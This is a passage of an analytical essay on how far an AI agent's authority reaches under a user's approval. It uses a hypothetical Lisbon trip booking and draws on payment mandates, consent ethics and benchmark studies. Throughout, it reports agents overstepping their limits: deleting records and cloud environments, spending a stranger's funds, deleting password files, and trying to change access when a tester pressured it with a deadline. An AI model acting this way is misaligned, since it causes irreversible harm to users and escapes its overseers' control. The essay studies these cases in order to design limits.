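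For example, a user asks for a business trip to London from March 15 to 18 and tells the model to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking, the model replies with a list: flights from San Francisco, assumed to be non-stop, three nights near Canary Wharf, airport transfers, a total budget of $4,000, and 24 hours to complete the reservations. The user hadn't given a budget or a deadline, so the model proposes both, and the user can correct them in the same exchange. The list doesn't mention whether the fares should be refundable, so even a careful confirmation can omit a detail that later causes trouble.

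Once the user agrees to a scope, OpenAI allows no exceptions, even for a step that seems to be in the user's best interest. If the agent can't finish the task within that scope, or a wider one would give a much better result, it must tell the user and ask for approval. This is stricter than view one, which allows exceptions in emergencies.

OpenAI's Model Spec bars models from hacking, deceiving, acquiring resources or starting other agents unless their instructions explicitly authorize it. The model that paid its Sepolia fees from a stranger's account seems to have broken the rule on acquiring resources. The tokens were worthless test money, but that is a poor excuse, because the Model Spec also tells models to act as if side effects will be real unless someone has told them otherwise, even when they are probably in a simulation. OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully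 reflect" the document.

OpenAI has since revised it. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) for August 18 list changes concerning teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance, and how models describe their capabilities and limits, along with unspecified small edits. None of the listed changes is about the scope of autonomy.

A limit that exists only in a conversation can disappear, as Summer Yue's instruction to wait did. Huang compares her case with Jason Lemkin's and concludes that neither product treated the user's constraint as durable. OpenAI recommends storing the scope as a record with separate fields, such as the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the platform can check and enforce it. Payment software that reads a €900 limit from such a record can enforce it even if the number is no longer in the model's context. Any agent that receives part of the work must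 operate under the same scope and obey the same requests to stop, which would fix the problem of a lead agent failing to pass on a condition.

Another option is for the service the agent uses to enforce the limit. OAuth is the protocol behind the screens where you let an app see your calendar. Its usual permissions are broad, so an app that can add one event can often change all of them. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request a specific action on a specific thing, such as viewing one dashboard or paying a named seller €45. The service can then refuse anything else. But Vuppala points out that the standard can't determine what Emily is entitled to delegate. Her employer has to decide that, and the application has to enforce the decision.

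He learned this from a test in which a tester told an agent that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request it was supposed to file and tried to change the permission itself. In the design he recommends, the agent can only check who has access, and a separate program grants access after an approver signs off. The application refuses a direct attempt by the agent to change access, whether the cause is a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning.

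Services can also use step-up permission, where an agent works with ordinary access until a riskier action requires stronger proof that the user agrees. Vuppala would accept a signed-in session as enough proof for routine requests. For riskier ones, he wants proof that the agent can't produce itself, such as a biometric check or a tap on a passkey (a login credential stored on the user's device). If an agent can click its own approve button, the record of the approval doesn't show that the user agreed.

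### One budget, from approval to refusal

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies these ideas to shopping. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop outsiders from manipulating a model with hidden instructions, so they treat every model as a potential attacker. The user's limits therefore go into digitally signed mandates, which conventional software checks before any money moves.

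A closed mandate covers one specific purchase, while an open mandate sets limits for purchases the agent hasn't found yet. When the user will be absent, they sign open mandates, and the agent later signs closed ones that must fit within them. One pair of open and closed mandates covers the goods and goes to the seller, and another covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. The Lisbon trip might work as follows.

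1. The agent turns the user's sentence into limits: one card, a total of €900, an expiry on Tuesday evening, and permission to make more than one payment. A screen that doesn't depend on a language model shows these to the user, who signs with a fingerprint.
2. The agent finds a flight, and the airline signs the contents of the cart. The agent uses its own digital key to sign a closed mandate for that cart and sends it, along with the user's open mandate, to the company that holds the card details.
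3. That company's software checks the purchase against the user's limits and releases a payment token for that purchase only. The train booking goes the same way, which brings the running total to €640.
4. After the strike, the agent submits a new cart for €340. The software adds it to the total, gets €980, and refuses. It returns a signed receipt with an error code.
5. The agent shows the €340 cart to the user on the same kind of screen. If the user signs for that cart, the purchase goes ahead. If the user is asleep, nothing happens.

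The protocol doesn't guarantee step 5. One of its error codes means that the mandate doesn't permit the purchase, which ends that attempt. Another means that the software couldn't confirm whether the purchase meets the limits, which can be a signal to bring the user back. An over-budget purchase seems to belong under the first code, so whoever builds the agent has to make sure that it asks the user after a refusal instead of just abandoning the task.

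The refusal also depends on the kind of limit. The protocol can cap each payment or the total, and €340 would pass a €900 cap on each payment. Under the rule for totals, the software adds up the approved payments, but the rule doesn't mention refunds. If the railway refunded €150 for the cancelled train, the user would have spent only €830, but the software might still count €980. The total is also reliable only if one party sees every payment, which may not be true for a user who connects two cards.

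Limits on what the agent may buy work better when the user can name the item in advance. The documentation's example is a particular limited-edition sneaker priced at $199, with a $200 limit and a mandate that lasts one hour. A traveler can't know in advance which train will still be running during a strike, so the Lisbon user could leave out the list of goods and rely mostly on the budget. Developers may also define new kinds of limits, such as one for journeys, but software that doesn't recognize a kind of limit must treat it as unmet.

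Whether the agent has to ask the user again after the strike depends largely on when the mandate expires. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent complete its task. If the task is buying tickets, the mandate could expire that afternoon, and any later rebooking would need a new signature. If the task is getting the user to Lisbon, the mandate has to last until Tuesday evening, and the agent can rebook without asking as long as the total stays under €900.

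AP2 has no emergency exception. If the agent can't reach the user, the software still rejects any purchase above the signed total, and the user may miss the conference. This is a real drawback of hard limits, but they also stop a manipulated agent from getting more money by inventing an emergency. Users who would rather pay €80 more than miss the conference can sign for a higher total in advance.

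### When a question is worth asking

A signed budget gives a yes-or-no answer. Many steps within the budget still leave the agent, or whoever designs it, to decide whether a question is worth the user's time. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the user would refuse the step.
- *L* is the loss if the agent takes a step the user would have refused.
- *d* is the chance that a user who gets the question notices the problem.
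- *c* is the cost of asking, including the interruption and any delay.

If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user always pays c, and a bad step still gets through whenever the user misses the problem. The expected cost is then c + p × L × (1 − d). Asking is better when

c + p × L × (1 − d) < p × L,

which simplifies to

**p × L × d > c.**

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance the user would refuse a step, the loss would be €500, and the time and patience a question takes are worth €3 to the user. Without a question, the expected loss is €10. If users always notice the problem when asked (d = 1), asking reduces the expected loss by €10 and is worthwhile. If only one user in five notices (d = 0.2), asking reduces it by €2, which is less than the €3 the question takes. Asking breaks even at d = 0.3.

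OpenAI's Model Spec also warns that a scope so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything. In the formula, every unnecessary question lowers d for the important ones. So €3 is too low a value for c if it covers only the few seconds an interruption takes and not the damage to later questions.

The rule can give a perverse result. If a company's prompts are so dull that people click through them, d is low, and under the rule the company should ask less often. But the company wrote the prompts, so it could rewrite them. It could also make the step reversible or, where the loss is large, have software block it. The company should treat a low d as a reason to make one of these changes before treating it as permission to go ahead without asking.

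An agent can also get p wrong. If it is sure the user would agree to a step, it will set p close to zero and never ask. This is dangerous because an agent that has misunderstood the task may be just as sure.

The rule also shouldn't override a limit the user has set. An agent can't justify a €980 purchase by calculating that asking isn't worth the interruption, because the user has already decided that purchases above €900 need a new decision. The rule also fails for steps that harm someone else. If L leaves out the other passenger's loss, the agent may take the held seat without asking anyone. If L includes that loss, the agent should ask the user under the rule, but the user has no right to give the seat away. The rule is useful for deciding which steps are worth an interruption, among those the user is entitled to approve and hasn't already ruled out.

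### Twenty small steps

The rule can fail even when every number in it is right. Suppose an agent takes twenty steps, each with an expected loss (p × L) of €0.80. A question costs €3, so no single step is worth asking about, even if the user is perfectly attentive. But together the steps carry an expected loss of €16, more than the cost of five questions.

The mistake is to compare the cost of a question with each step separately. One question about all twenty steps would save €16 if the user always noticed problems (d = 1) and €3.20 if d were 0.2, so it would be worth €3 in either case. An agent could keep a running total of what a question about the steps so far would save, and ask once the total exceeds €3. With d = 1, it would ask after the fourth step, at €3.20. With d = 0.2, it would ask after the nineteenth. This assumes that the user can still undo the earlier steps and that reviewing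 a list takes no longer than reviewing one item. Neither is always true, and a user who has to check nineteen steps is more likely to miss a problem.

The problem is harder when the loss comes from several steps together. Suppose the Lisbon agent finds a Sunday flight that is €60 cheaper. It asks to move Monday's staff meeting, then to book the flight, then to book two extra hotel nights that still fit the budget, and the user approves each request. On Sunday evening, in Lisbon, the user remembers that their daughter starts school the next morning. The three steps were each fine alone, and adding up their small risks would not have predicted the result.

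Huang argues that approved operations can add up to an outcome nobody approved. In one of Huang's examples, Amazon's engineers had authorized an AI coding tool to help with their work. The tool decided to delete and recreate a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. The engineers had never authorized it to judge that this was the right way to fix a problem.

Huang describes a Google DeepMind proposal that nobody should give an agent a task unless software can verify the outcome. Huang infers that if an instruction's outcome can't be specified formally, the user has granted the agent a license instead of defining a task. The proposal is too strict as a condition for using agents, because nobody can formally specify a tidy inbox. Verifying what can be verified still helps. Software can check that the Lisbon user will arrive by Tuesday evening for under €900, even though it can't check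 that the trip suits their life.

Budgets address the cumulative problem by capping the total instead of judging each step. They also stop an agent from getting around a €100 limit per payment by paying €300 in four installments. A budget can also cover things other than money. For example, a user could allow an agent to send ten emails, delete fifty messages or deal with three new companies before it has to ask for approval again. But a budget only limits what it counts. The Sunday trip stayed under €900, and a limit on emails wouldn't have helped either.

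Checkpoints suit that case better. The agent stops after a certain number of steps, or before its first irreversible one, and shows the user the outcome it is working toward. "You would leave on Sunday morning and be back on Wednesday" might have reminded the user about school, while "Book two extra nights?" didn't. Huang notes that some coding tools already work this way and ask the user to approve a desired end state before the agent writes any code.

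However, the agent usually writes the checkpoint summary and can leave things out, as it did in the Sepolia case. The summary would be safer if its facts came from a log the agent can't edit, like the one in which Vuppala's design records refused attempts. Stopping halfway can also cause harm, such as leaving the user with a flight but no hotel. OpenAI therefore tells models to prepare for a sudden shutdown before they take irreversible steps, for example by making backups and recording how to reverse their actions.

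### The six Lisbon steps under the triggers

| Step | What sets off a question | When the agent should ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Non-refundable booking | Irreversible and fairly costly, though within the limit | When the user hands over the errand |
| 2. Login code | A new use of the inbox, to prove who the user is | When the user hands over the errand, or when an airline requires an account |
| 3. Rebooking at €980 | Over the budget, after a change in circumstances | As soon as the strike affects the trip |
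| 4. Moving the talk | Affects other people and serves a different purpose | In the same message as the rebooking |
| 5. Membership | Binds the user after the trip ends | Before joining, or when the user hands over the errand |
| 6. The held seat | Nothing, because the user can't approve it | Never; the agent should leave the seat alone |

Under both earlier views, the user's approval covered the €640 booking (step 1), but under view four the agent might still need to ask. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the user would refuse a non-refundable fare and would lose the whole €640. The expected loss is €12.80, so a question that costs €3 is worth asking if the user is attentive, but not if d is 0.2. The question is almost no trouble while the user is still writing the request, so the agent should ask about refundable fares then.

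The login code (step 2) is the kind of check that step-up permission relies on, but an agent that reads the inbox can pass it without the user. The user can read out the code or agree in advance that the agent may use codes from travel companies.

The rebooking (step 3) needs a fresh approval because it would exceed the spending limit. Asking would also save an expected €20.40, even with d = 0.2, if there were a 30% chance that the user would refuse to spend another €340. While it waits for an answer, the agent may look for a bus or a slower train that costs no more than the remaining €260, because the original approval still covers that.

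OpenAI has an example similar to the talk (step 4). When a user is having difficulty with a colleague, the model may suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message them on its own. Writing to a conference organizer is less delicate, but it's still the user's choice whether to write.

For the membership (step 5), whether the agent asks depends on how it counts the loss. If there is a 5% chance that the user would refuse, and the agent counts only the first month, the expected loss is €1.75, so it doesn't ask. If it counts a year, the expected loss is €21, and asking is worthwhile even with d = 0.2. A budget might not catch the problem either, because before the strike €35 would have fit easily within the remaining €260. It is safest for the agent to ask whenever a step creates a commitment, whatever the first payment costs.

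The agent shouldn't ask the user about the held seat (step 6). OpenAI prohibits hacking unless the model's instructions explicitly authorize it. That exception makes sense for a company that wants an agent to test its own website, but a traveler has no such authority over a booking site. The agent can tell the user that the train is full, and perhaps that the site has a fault, and look for another way to Lisbon.

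The triggers would interrupt this user only twice. When the user sends the request, the agent asks about refundable fares, login codes from airlines, and memberships. After the strike, it sends one message saying that a new ticket would bring the total to €980, that a bus within the budget would arrive too late for the talk, and that the user could write to the organizer, who might be able to offer another slot.

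## Can approval be informed when nobody knows the path?

Signing a €900 budget or answering a question about memberships protects the Lisbon user only if they understand what they are agreeing to. A patient who signs a form without knowing which operation it describes hasn't meaningfully consented to that operation. Someone who types a sentence to an agent may know even less about what will follow, because nobody could tell them. If that makes the approval invalid, it no longer matters what the approval covers. Only view three would still hold, because attribution doesn't depend on anyone's consent.

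### The argument from the unknown path

The skeptical argument has five steps.

1. Approval is informed only if the person understands what they are approving.
2. Someone who approves an agent's task is approving its action path, the steps it will take.
3. At the time of approval, the path does not exist.
4. Nobody can understand something that doesn't exist yet.
5. So approval of an agent's task cannot be informed.

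A user couldn't read every possible path before approving a task. An agent that chooses among five options at each of thirty steps has 5³⁰ possible paths, or about 9 × 10²⁰, which would take about thirty trillion years to read at one per second. Most would be absurd, but keeping only one in a million would still leave about 9 × 10¹⁴. Developers can't review them all for the user either. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access control for AI agents, treats listing every allowed operation as infeasible.

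Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, ask how anyone could give "truly informed" consent to an agent that works on its own. In their example, an agent plans a trip to Vietnam and makes decisions about insurance, cancellation terms and hotels. They don't separate the difficulty of following the agent's reasoning from the difficulty of predicting its choices. Being unable to follow the reasoning is common and often harmless, since few patients could follow their surgeon's. The argument above is about being unable to predict the choices.

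Onora O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that people always consent to something under a description, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to what the description implies, to the effects of the thing described, or to its more specific details. Someone can agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news, if nobody explained what a positive result would mean. Similarly, "get me to Lisbon" implies buying a ticket from some carrier and causes that carrier to store the user's details. On O'Neill's account, a user who agrees to be taken to Lisbon has not thereby agreed to the purchase or the data storage.

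She also rejects two easy solutions. She rejects treating silence as consent because people would then consent to everything they don't protest. She rejects providing more information because patients already have more fine print than they can read.

### What else a user could agree to

The weak point is step 2. A user can approve a path when the job is short, such as cancelling a dentist's appointment. For longer jobs, they can agree to an outcome, a set of limits, or someone else's discretion, and they can do so before the path exists.

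The Lisbon user understands that they will be in Lisbon by Tuesday evening. But O'Neill's point still applies, because agreeing to that outcome doesn't mean agreeing to every way of reaching it, such as travelling in a stolen seat.

With limits, the user knows something about every path the agent could take, including paths nobody has foreseen. Under a €900 cap on tickets, for example, the user doesn't know which path the agent will take but knows that it won't spend more than €900 on tickets.

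Some evidence suggests that users care more about the limits on what an agent may do than about the path it takes. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that they gave it wide latitude on advice and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. When they regretted delegating, they objected to unauthorized actions rather than wrong answers. Students may not be typical users, but people judge human assistants in roughly the same way.

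Granting discretion goes further than setting limits. A diner who tells the chef to choose the dishes has agreed to let someone else decide, and can understand that arrangement before the chef has chosen anything.

O'Neill's point still seems to be a problem for both. "Any ticket under €900" is a general description, while an overnight bus with three changes is a specific one, and consent to the first is not supposed to carry over to the second. The best reply comes from a later account that O'Neill developed with the philosopher Neil Manson in a 2007 book. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* draws on that book for the idea that consent waives ethical requirements in limited ways and in particular contexts. On this account, the user agrees not to complain about a class of purchases. They need not have had the bus in mind, because buying it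 falls in that class.

The warning then applies to how someone describes the class. O'Neill holds that consent doesn't justify an action if the description misstates it or leaves out something important. "Manage my travel" would be a poor description of a setting that also lets the agent read login codes. A description is also wrong if it includes a limit that doesn't hold. Once Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait, she was like a patient whose consent form describes a different operation.

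### Consent to what nobody can foresee

Medicine has a version of this problem that can't be fully solved by describing the treatment differently. Psychedelic-assisted therapy might change what a patient cares about, and a patient who hasn't had the experience can't know what that would be like. Some bioethicists conclude that nobody can give informed consent to such a treatment. Taylor argues more generally, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, that ignorance can undermine a person's consent while leaving their autonomy intact. On this view, the Lisbon user's request could be entirely their own decision and still fail as consent to what the agent does.

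Daniel Villiger takes the other side, according to *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (2025), a comment on his work. He holds that informed consent can remain valid even when nobody can remove the ignorance. A patient can understand and accept that an outcome is unpredictable, provided the doctor is open about it. Withholding the treatment to protect the patient's consent would take away the choice that informed consent is meant to preserve. *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance* (2022) describes a related mismatch between the standard account of informed consent and the widespread view that research and treatment are permissible when knowledge is only partial, as it is at the start of every drug trial.

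A more radical answer is that valid consent doesn't require understanding. *Advance research directives* considers this for people who agree now to take part in research after they lose the capacity to decide, even though nobody can yet tell them much about the study. This might work where an ethics board reviews the study, but it is much too permissive for AI agents, because a company could then count any click as valid consent, however little the user understood.

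Villiger's defense seems right, but it excuses only ignorance that nobody can remove, such as not knowing which path an agent will take to Lisbon next week. A company whose agent has handled 100,000 trips knows, or could easily find out, how often the agent bought non-refundable fares, opened accounts or exceeded budgets. If the company keeps those figures to itself, it is partly responsible for the user's ignorance, and the comparison with an honest doctor fails.

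Cecil Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects developers sued for negligence to claim that a harm was unforeseeable because it came about in a novel or complex way. A company that argues this would struggle to argue that its customer gave informed consent to the same chain of events.

*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) makes the argument closest to the case of AI agents. It concerns AI products that change how they work after the user has accepted the terms. The article concedes that informed consent to certain kinds of AI is impossible, because we can't know what we are agreeing to when we consent. But the same kind of ignorance exists elsewhere without undermining consent, which the article explains by arguing that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect the person's autonomy. So even if the skeptic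 is right about step 5, the approval could still count, depending on the institutions around it.

### Powers of attorney and managed money

The law already lets people authorize others to use their own judgment on matters far more important than a trip. A power of attorney is a document that authorizes one person to act for another. Someone moving abroad can use one to let a sister sell their house without knowing who will buy it or for how much.

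The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many American states have enacted, sets duties that the signer need not write down. The sister must act in good faith, stay within the powers granted, and follow the signer's reasonable expectations as far as she knows them, and otherwise act in the signer's best interest. Some powers, such as making gifts, changing who receives a life insurance payout, and passing the authority on to someone else, must be named in the document even if it grants general authority. The drafters evidently thought people signing a general form wouldn't have those acts in mind.

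In a discretionary investment mandate, a client lets a manager trade without asking about each purchase, within written limits on things like the kinds of assets and the level of risk. The client can't predict next year's trades, just as a traveler can't predict an AI agent's steps. In the United States, brokers need prior written authorization for this kind of discretion under Rule 3260 of FINRA, the body that oversees them. Narrower discretion requires less formality. If the customer names the security and the amount and leaves only the price and timing to the broker, the broker doesn't need written authorization, but the discretion normally ends with that business day.

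The signer in these cases knows no more about the path than the user of an AI agent does, but the two differ in what else they can rely on.

| What the person relies on | Power of attorney | Investment mandate | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known limits | The powers listed, with some excluded unless named | Kinds of assets, level of risk | A budget or settings screen, if the product has one |
| Duties | The attorney owes good faith and can be sued | The manager owes duties, and regulators supervise the firm | None on the software; the company's depend on its contract and consumer law |
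| Track record | Often a relative or a lawyer the signer knows | Past results, license, disciplinary history | Little, and an update can make it out of date |
| Revocation | At any time while the signer has capacity | At any time, subject to the contract | The user can usually stop the agent, but not recall what it has sent |

Approval of an AI agent comes closest to being informed when it sets limits, which payment software can enforce through AP2's signed mandates. According to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, Europe's updated digital identity rules allow a "wallet" to carry proof of an agent's authority, including its caps, duration and authorized actions. Limits stated in ordinary language are less dependable. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper that treats a mandate as a record the principal creates and can revoke, warns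 that the agent may take in something different from what the principal meant, and that the principal can't observe the difference directly. An agent can repeat its instructions back, as a sister selling a house for her sibling could over the phone, but its later steps may not follow from what it repeated.

The largest gap concerns duties to the user. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) compares AI agents with the surrogates who make medical decisions for patients who can't, and argues that agents don't gain privately from the content they access for their users. That may be true of the software, but companies have their own interests. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose goals may influence an agent. Consumer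 law doesn't fully close the gap. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that its statutes are written for a human buyer who receives the disclosures and judges them before the purchase.

An agent's track record is useful only if the agent stays the same. Jason Lemkin had eight good days with his coding agent before it deleted his records. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues point out that an agent that has passed an audit may later behave differently because of updates, new tools or changes by its developers. A traveler may trust an agent after ten good trips without knowing that the company replaced its model last week.

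Revoking permission doesn't always work with human agents either. If an agent sells a house under a power of attorney that the owner has revoked, a buyer who hadn't heard about the revocation may be able to keep the house. Software makes this problem more frequent. Prindle Institute's *When You Withdraw Permission From an AI Agent, Who Has to Listen?* gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an assistant to arrange a repair visit for an elderly neighbor, then cancels when the neighbor changes her mind. The screen shows that the task has stopped, but the contractor already has the work order and a reminder still goes out the next morning.

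An ordinary user of an AI agent therefore has one of the four supports in part and the others only weakly. Approval of an agent's discretion can still be valid, because a €40 restaurant booking needs less support than the sale of a house. But a user who writes "do whatever you think is best" has given something much weaker than a power of attorney, even if the words are broader.

### An address that can't be taken back

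Jenkins and colleagues report on a workshop in Valencia in March 2026, where thirty experts spent three days discussing the future of AI agents. Their paper records expert judgment and doesn't measure how users behave. The participants saw existing consent rules as built for a single event, in which someone agrees to an action, the action happens, and the consent is used up.

In one example, a user tells an agent to reserve a table. The agent gives the user's address to one restaurant, the reservation fails, and the agent tries another. The first restaurant now has the user's address even though the booking failed, and the user might have preferred to deal only with the second.

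The user could have been happy with the outcome and the price. A budget wouldn't have caught the problem, because a failed booking costs nothing but still gives the user's address to another business. For their approval to be informed about this, the user would need to limit who receives their data, for example by saying "give my address only to the restaurant that confirms the booking."

The workshop's experts noted that withdrawing consent may not help either. If the first agent has passed part of the work to another, the second may keep working, and the businesses that received the data may have stored it.

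### What the user would have to know

*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the law and economics of AI agents, offers a useful starting list of what users know when they explicitly authorize an agent: which agent it is, which data it can see, how long its access lasts, what it may do, and which actions need separate confirmation. None of these items requires knowing the path the agent will take, and a company could fit them on one screen.

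The user should also know the worst result that the limits allow. With a total of €900 and no recurring payments, the worst case is losing €900 and missing the conference. With access to an inbox, nobody can say in advance how bad the worst case could be, because an email the agent sends in the user's name might lose them a friend or a job. A person can give informed approval to an unknown path when they know the most they can lose. For some kinds of access they don't know this, which seems to be the strongest remaining part of the skeptical argument.

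The user also needs to know what several permissions allow in combination. Armesto and Kolb (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of Intent* that an institution may let the same person draft and approve payments but forbid them from doing both in one transaction. For the Lisbon user, the risky pair is access to the card and the inbox, because the agent could confirm its own unusual purchases with codes that the bank emails.

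Armesto and Kolb, who work at a software company, argue that organizations already delegate by approving rules rather than each action, and that the same should work for agents. In their example, an employee's trip needs rebooking because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same, and the fare rises by no more than $200. Even then, it may only hold the fare and draft a notification, and it must release the hold if nobody approves. Under these rules, the employer can give informed approval without knowing which flight the agent will find.

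The rules have to mean the same thing each time, or the user can't know what they approved. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring this by rewording the rules without changing their meaning and comparing what the agent may do under each version. Suppose the original wording allows ten actions, and the new wording allows eight of those and two others. The two versions disagree about four actions out of twelve, so the stability score is 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67. A spending cap that payment software enforces should score 1, while "only reasonable travel expenses", as a language model interprets it, might score much lower. They haven't tested the measure on real agents, and they add that authorization under a rule doesn't make the rule a good one.

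Finally, the user should know that the plan may change but the limits won't. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that people often understand agents mainly through what they can see. It recommends that permission systems keep their boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. A user who sees a sensible plan on the screen may mistake it for a limit, even though the agent can abandon it.

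### Which Lisbon steps an informed user would have approved

Suppose the Lisbon user had seen a screen like this before the agent started: "Train and plane tickets for this trip, up to €900 in total, on this card, until Tuesday evening. Tickets may be non-refundable, so you could lose the full amount. The agent can search your inbox for travel details."

The €640 booking (step 1) falls within an informed approval. The sentence about refunds matters because a user who assumes unused tickets are refundable has misjudged the worst case, even if they agreed to the correct total.

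The user's approval doesn't cover the rebooking (step 3) because it costs too much. If the user had approved €1,000, the rebooking would be covered, even though they had never thought about a strike. They would have understood that the agent might spend that much on tickets, whatever the reason for the second purchase.

Using the login code (step 2) falls outside the approval, as it did on the narrow view. The company could fix that by adding a sentence about codes from airlines, but an honest sentence about access to every code in the inbox would be much harder to write.

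The approval doesn't cover the membership (step 5) because the screen mentions only tickets. If the screen had listed "travel purchases", the membership might have fit that wording and, before the strike, the budget. But the user would have believed they could lose at most €900, which is false if a monthly charge has no end date.

Even if the user had also ticked a box for "send email about this trip," it would be doubtful that they had approved emailing the organizer (step 4), because most people would picture a question to the hotel about late check-in. A box limited to carriers and hotels would be easier to understand, and it would not permit an email to the organizer about the talk.

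The held seat (step 6) is the exception, because more information wouldn't help. A user who knew exactly how the agent planned to get the seat and still approved would only be more to blame.

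## Can an agent tell where its authority ends?

Payment software can enforce the €900 cap on the Lisbon trip, but most other limits depend entirely on the model's own judgment. View one relies on the agent to interpret the request sensibly, and view four relies on it to recognize many of the triggers, so both views have a serious problem if models do these things badly.

An agent can overstep its authority for different reasons, and a bank statement won't show which one applied. If the user has two hotel bookings and says to cancel "the hotel", an agent that cancels the wrong one has misread the instruction. If it joins the €35 membership without considering that a monthly charge differs from a fare, it has missed a limit. If it notes that €980 is over the user's €900 limit and buys anyway, it has knowingly crossed one.

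The remedies differ too. A more exact request or a clarifying question prevents a misreading, and writing the limit down helps an agent that would have missed it. Neither stops an agent that knows the limit and goes past it, so the user needs a control outside the model that blocks the step.

### Guessing instead of asking

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on software maintenance jobs, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They wrote 69 tasks based on documented incidents and known tool behavior, then reworded each one 32 ways without changing the correct action. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named the object, and whether a mistake would reach a shared or live system. Five combinations of agent product and model ran all 2,208 prompts with confirmation requests switched off, and automatic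 checks compared the system before and after.

The agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract applies that range to all runs, but many runs ended without any action. The agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

Vague references caused the most errors. When the request named one object exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects, they did so in only 8.6% of those runs and acted on the wrong object in 75.1%. These errors look like avoidable misreadings, because the agent could see the candidates and could have asked which one the user meant.

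The stakes made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0% when it would reach a shared or live system. In the formula for when a question is worth asking, L is the loss from a bad step, and these agents behaved almost as if L didn't matter. Ji and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous object gives the agent a missing detail to ask about, which a dangerous step doesn't. The result counts against view four, since its most familiar triggers depend on how much harm a step could do. But the test signalled danger only through wording and at only two levels, so a stronger cue might have had more effect.

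How often an agent asked the user a question depended on the model and the product around it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, asked in 38.3% of runs in one product and 44.5% in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. One small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own Codex but 10.5% inside OpenCode, an independent product. Codex may have a built-in way to ask the user that explains the difference, but nobody tested this.

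Those models were small or dated by the autumn of 2026. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model until September. (This Huang is not the one who wrote about permission logs.) They took 48 computer tasks with complete instructions and made six incomplete versions of each, leaving the goal, the background information or the restrictions either ambiguous or missing. Five models worked through all of them in four harnesses, the programs that run a model's tool calls and manage its record. Across 20,160 runs, agents treated a missing goal very differently from a missing restriction.

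| What the agent received | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Most agents failed to finish when they had no goal, and some of them stopped to ask. Agents without the restrictions finished as often as usual but broke the rules in nearly every run.

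The scoring behind the 4.7% held agents to rules nobody had told them, so breaking one was not disobedience. When the rules were stated, the same agents obeyed in 98.7% of runs, so they can clearly follow a limit they have been given. The low figure is evidence that they rarely treat the absence of stated limits as a reason to check. Some of the unstated rules protected credentials, though, which a careful employee might leave alone without being told.

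Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions would have helped. They replaced each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result for the same task under complete instructions, as if the user had answered fully. When the instructions left out a goal, the share of runs that succeeded rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When they left out restrictions, the share that kept to the rules rose only from 4.7% to 9.4%, because the agents seldom asked about restrictions. The rate of asking also varied by product. One harness asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, and the other three asked in 8.5% to 10.7%.

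Other tests let the agent ask questions and get answers. *LHAW* (2026) gives agents a question-answering tool that has access to the original, complete request, and measures how much each question improves the result. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that models in the LHAW test followed widely different strategies, and describes another test, HiL-Bench, that penalizes unnecessary questions as well as missed ones. View four depends on agents avoiding both mistakes.

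### The effect of a written limit

If agents mostly miss limits and seldom defy them, stating those limits in the request should prevent much of the overstepping. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested this with 76 pairs of harmless tasks. The tasks in each pair differed only in that one included text stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the company's Sonnet 4.6 model, took at least one out-of-scope action in 3.9% of runs with that text and 15.8% without it. With another developer's model, GLM-4.6, the rates were 0.0% and 17.1%.

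In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

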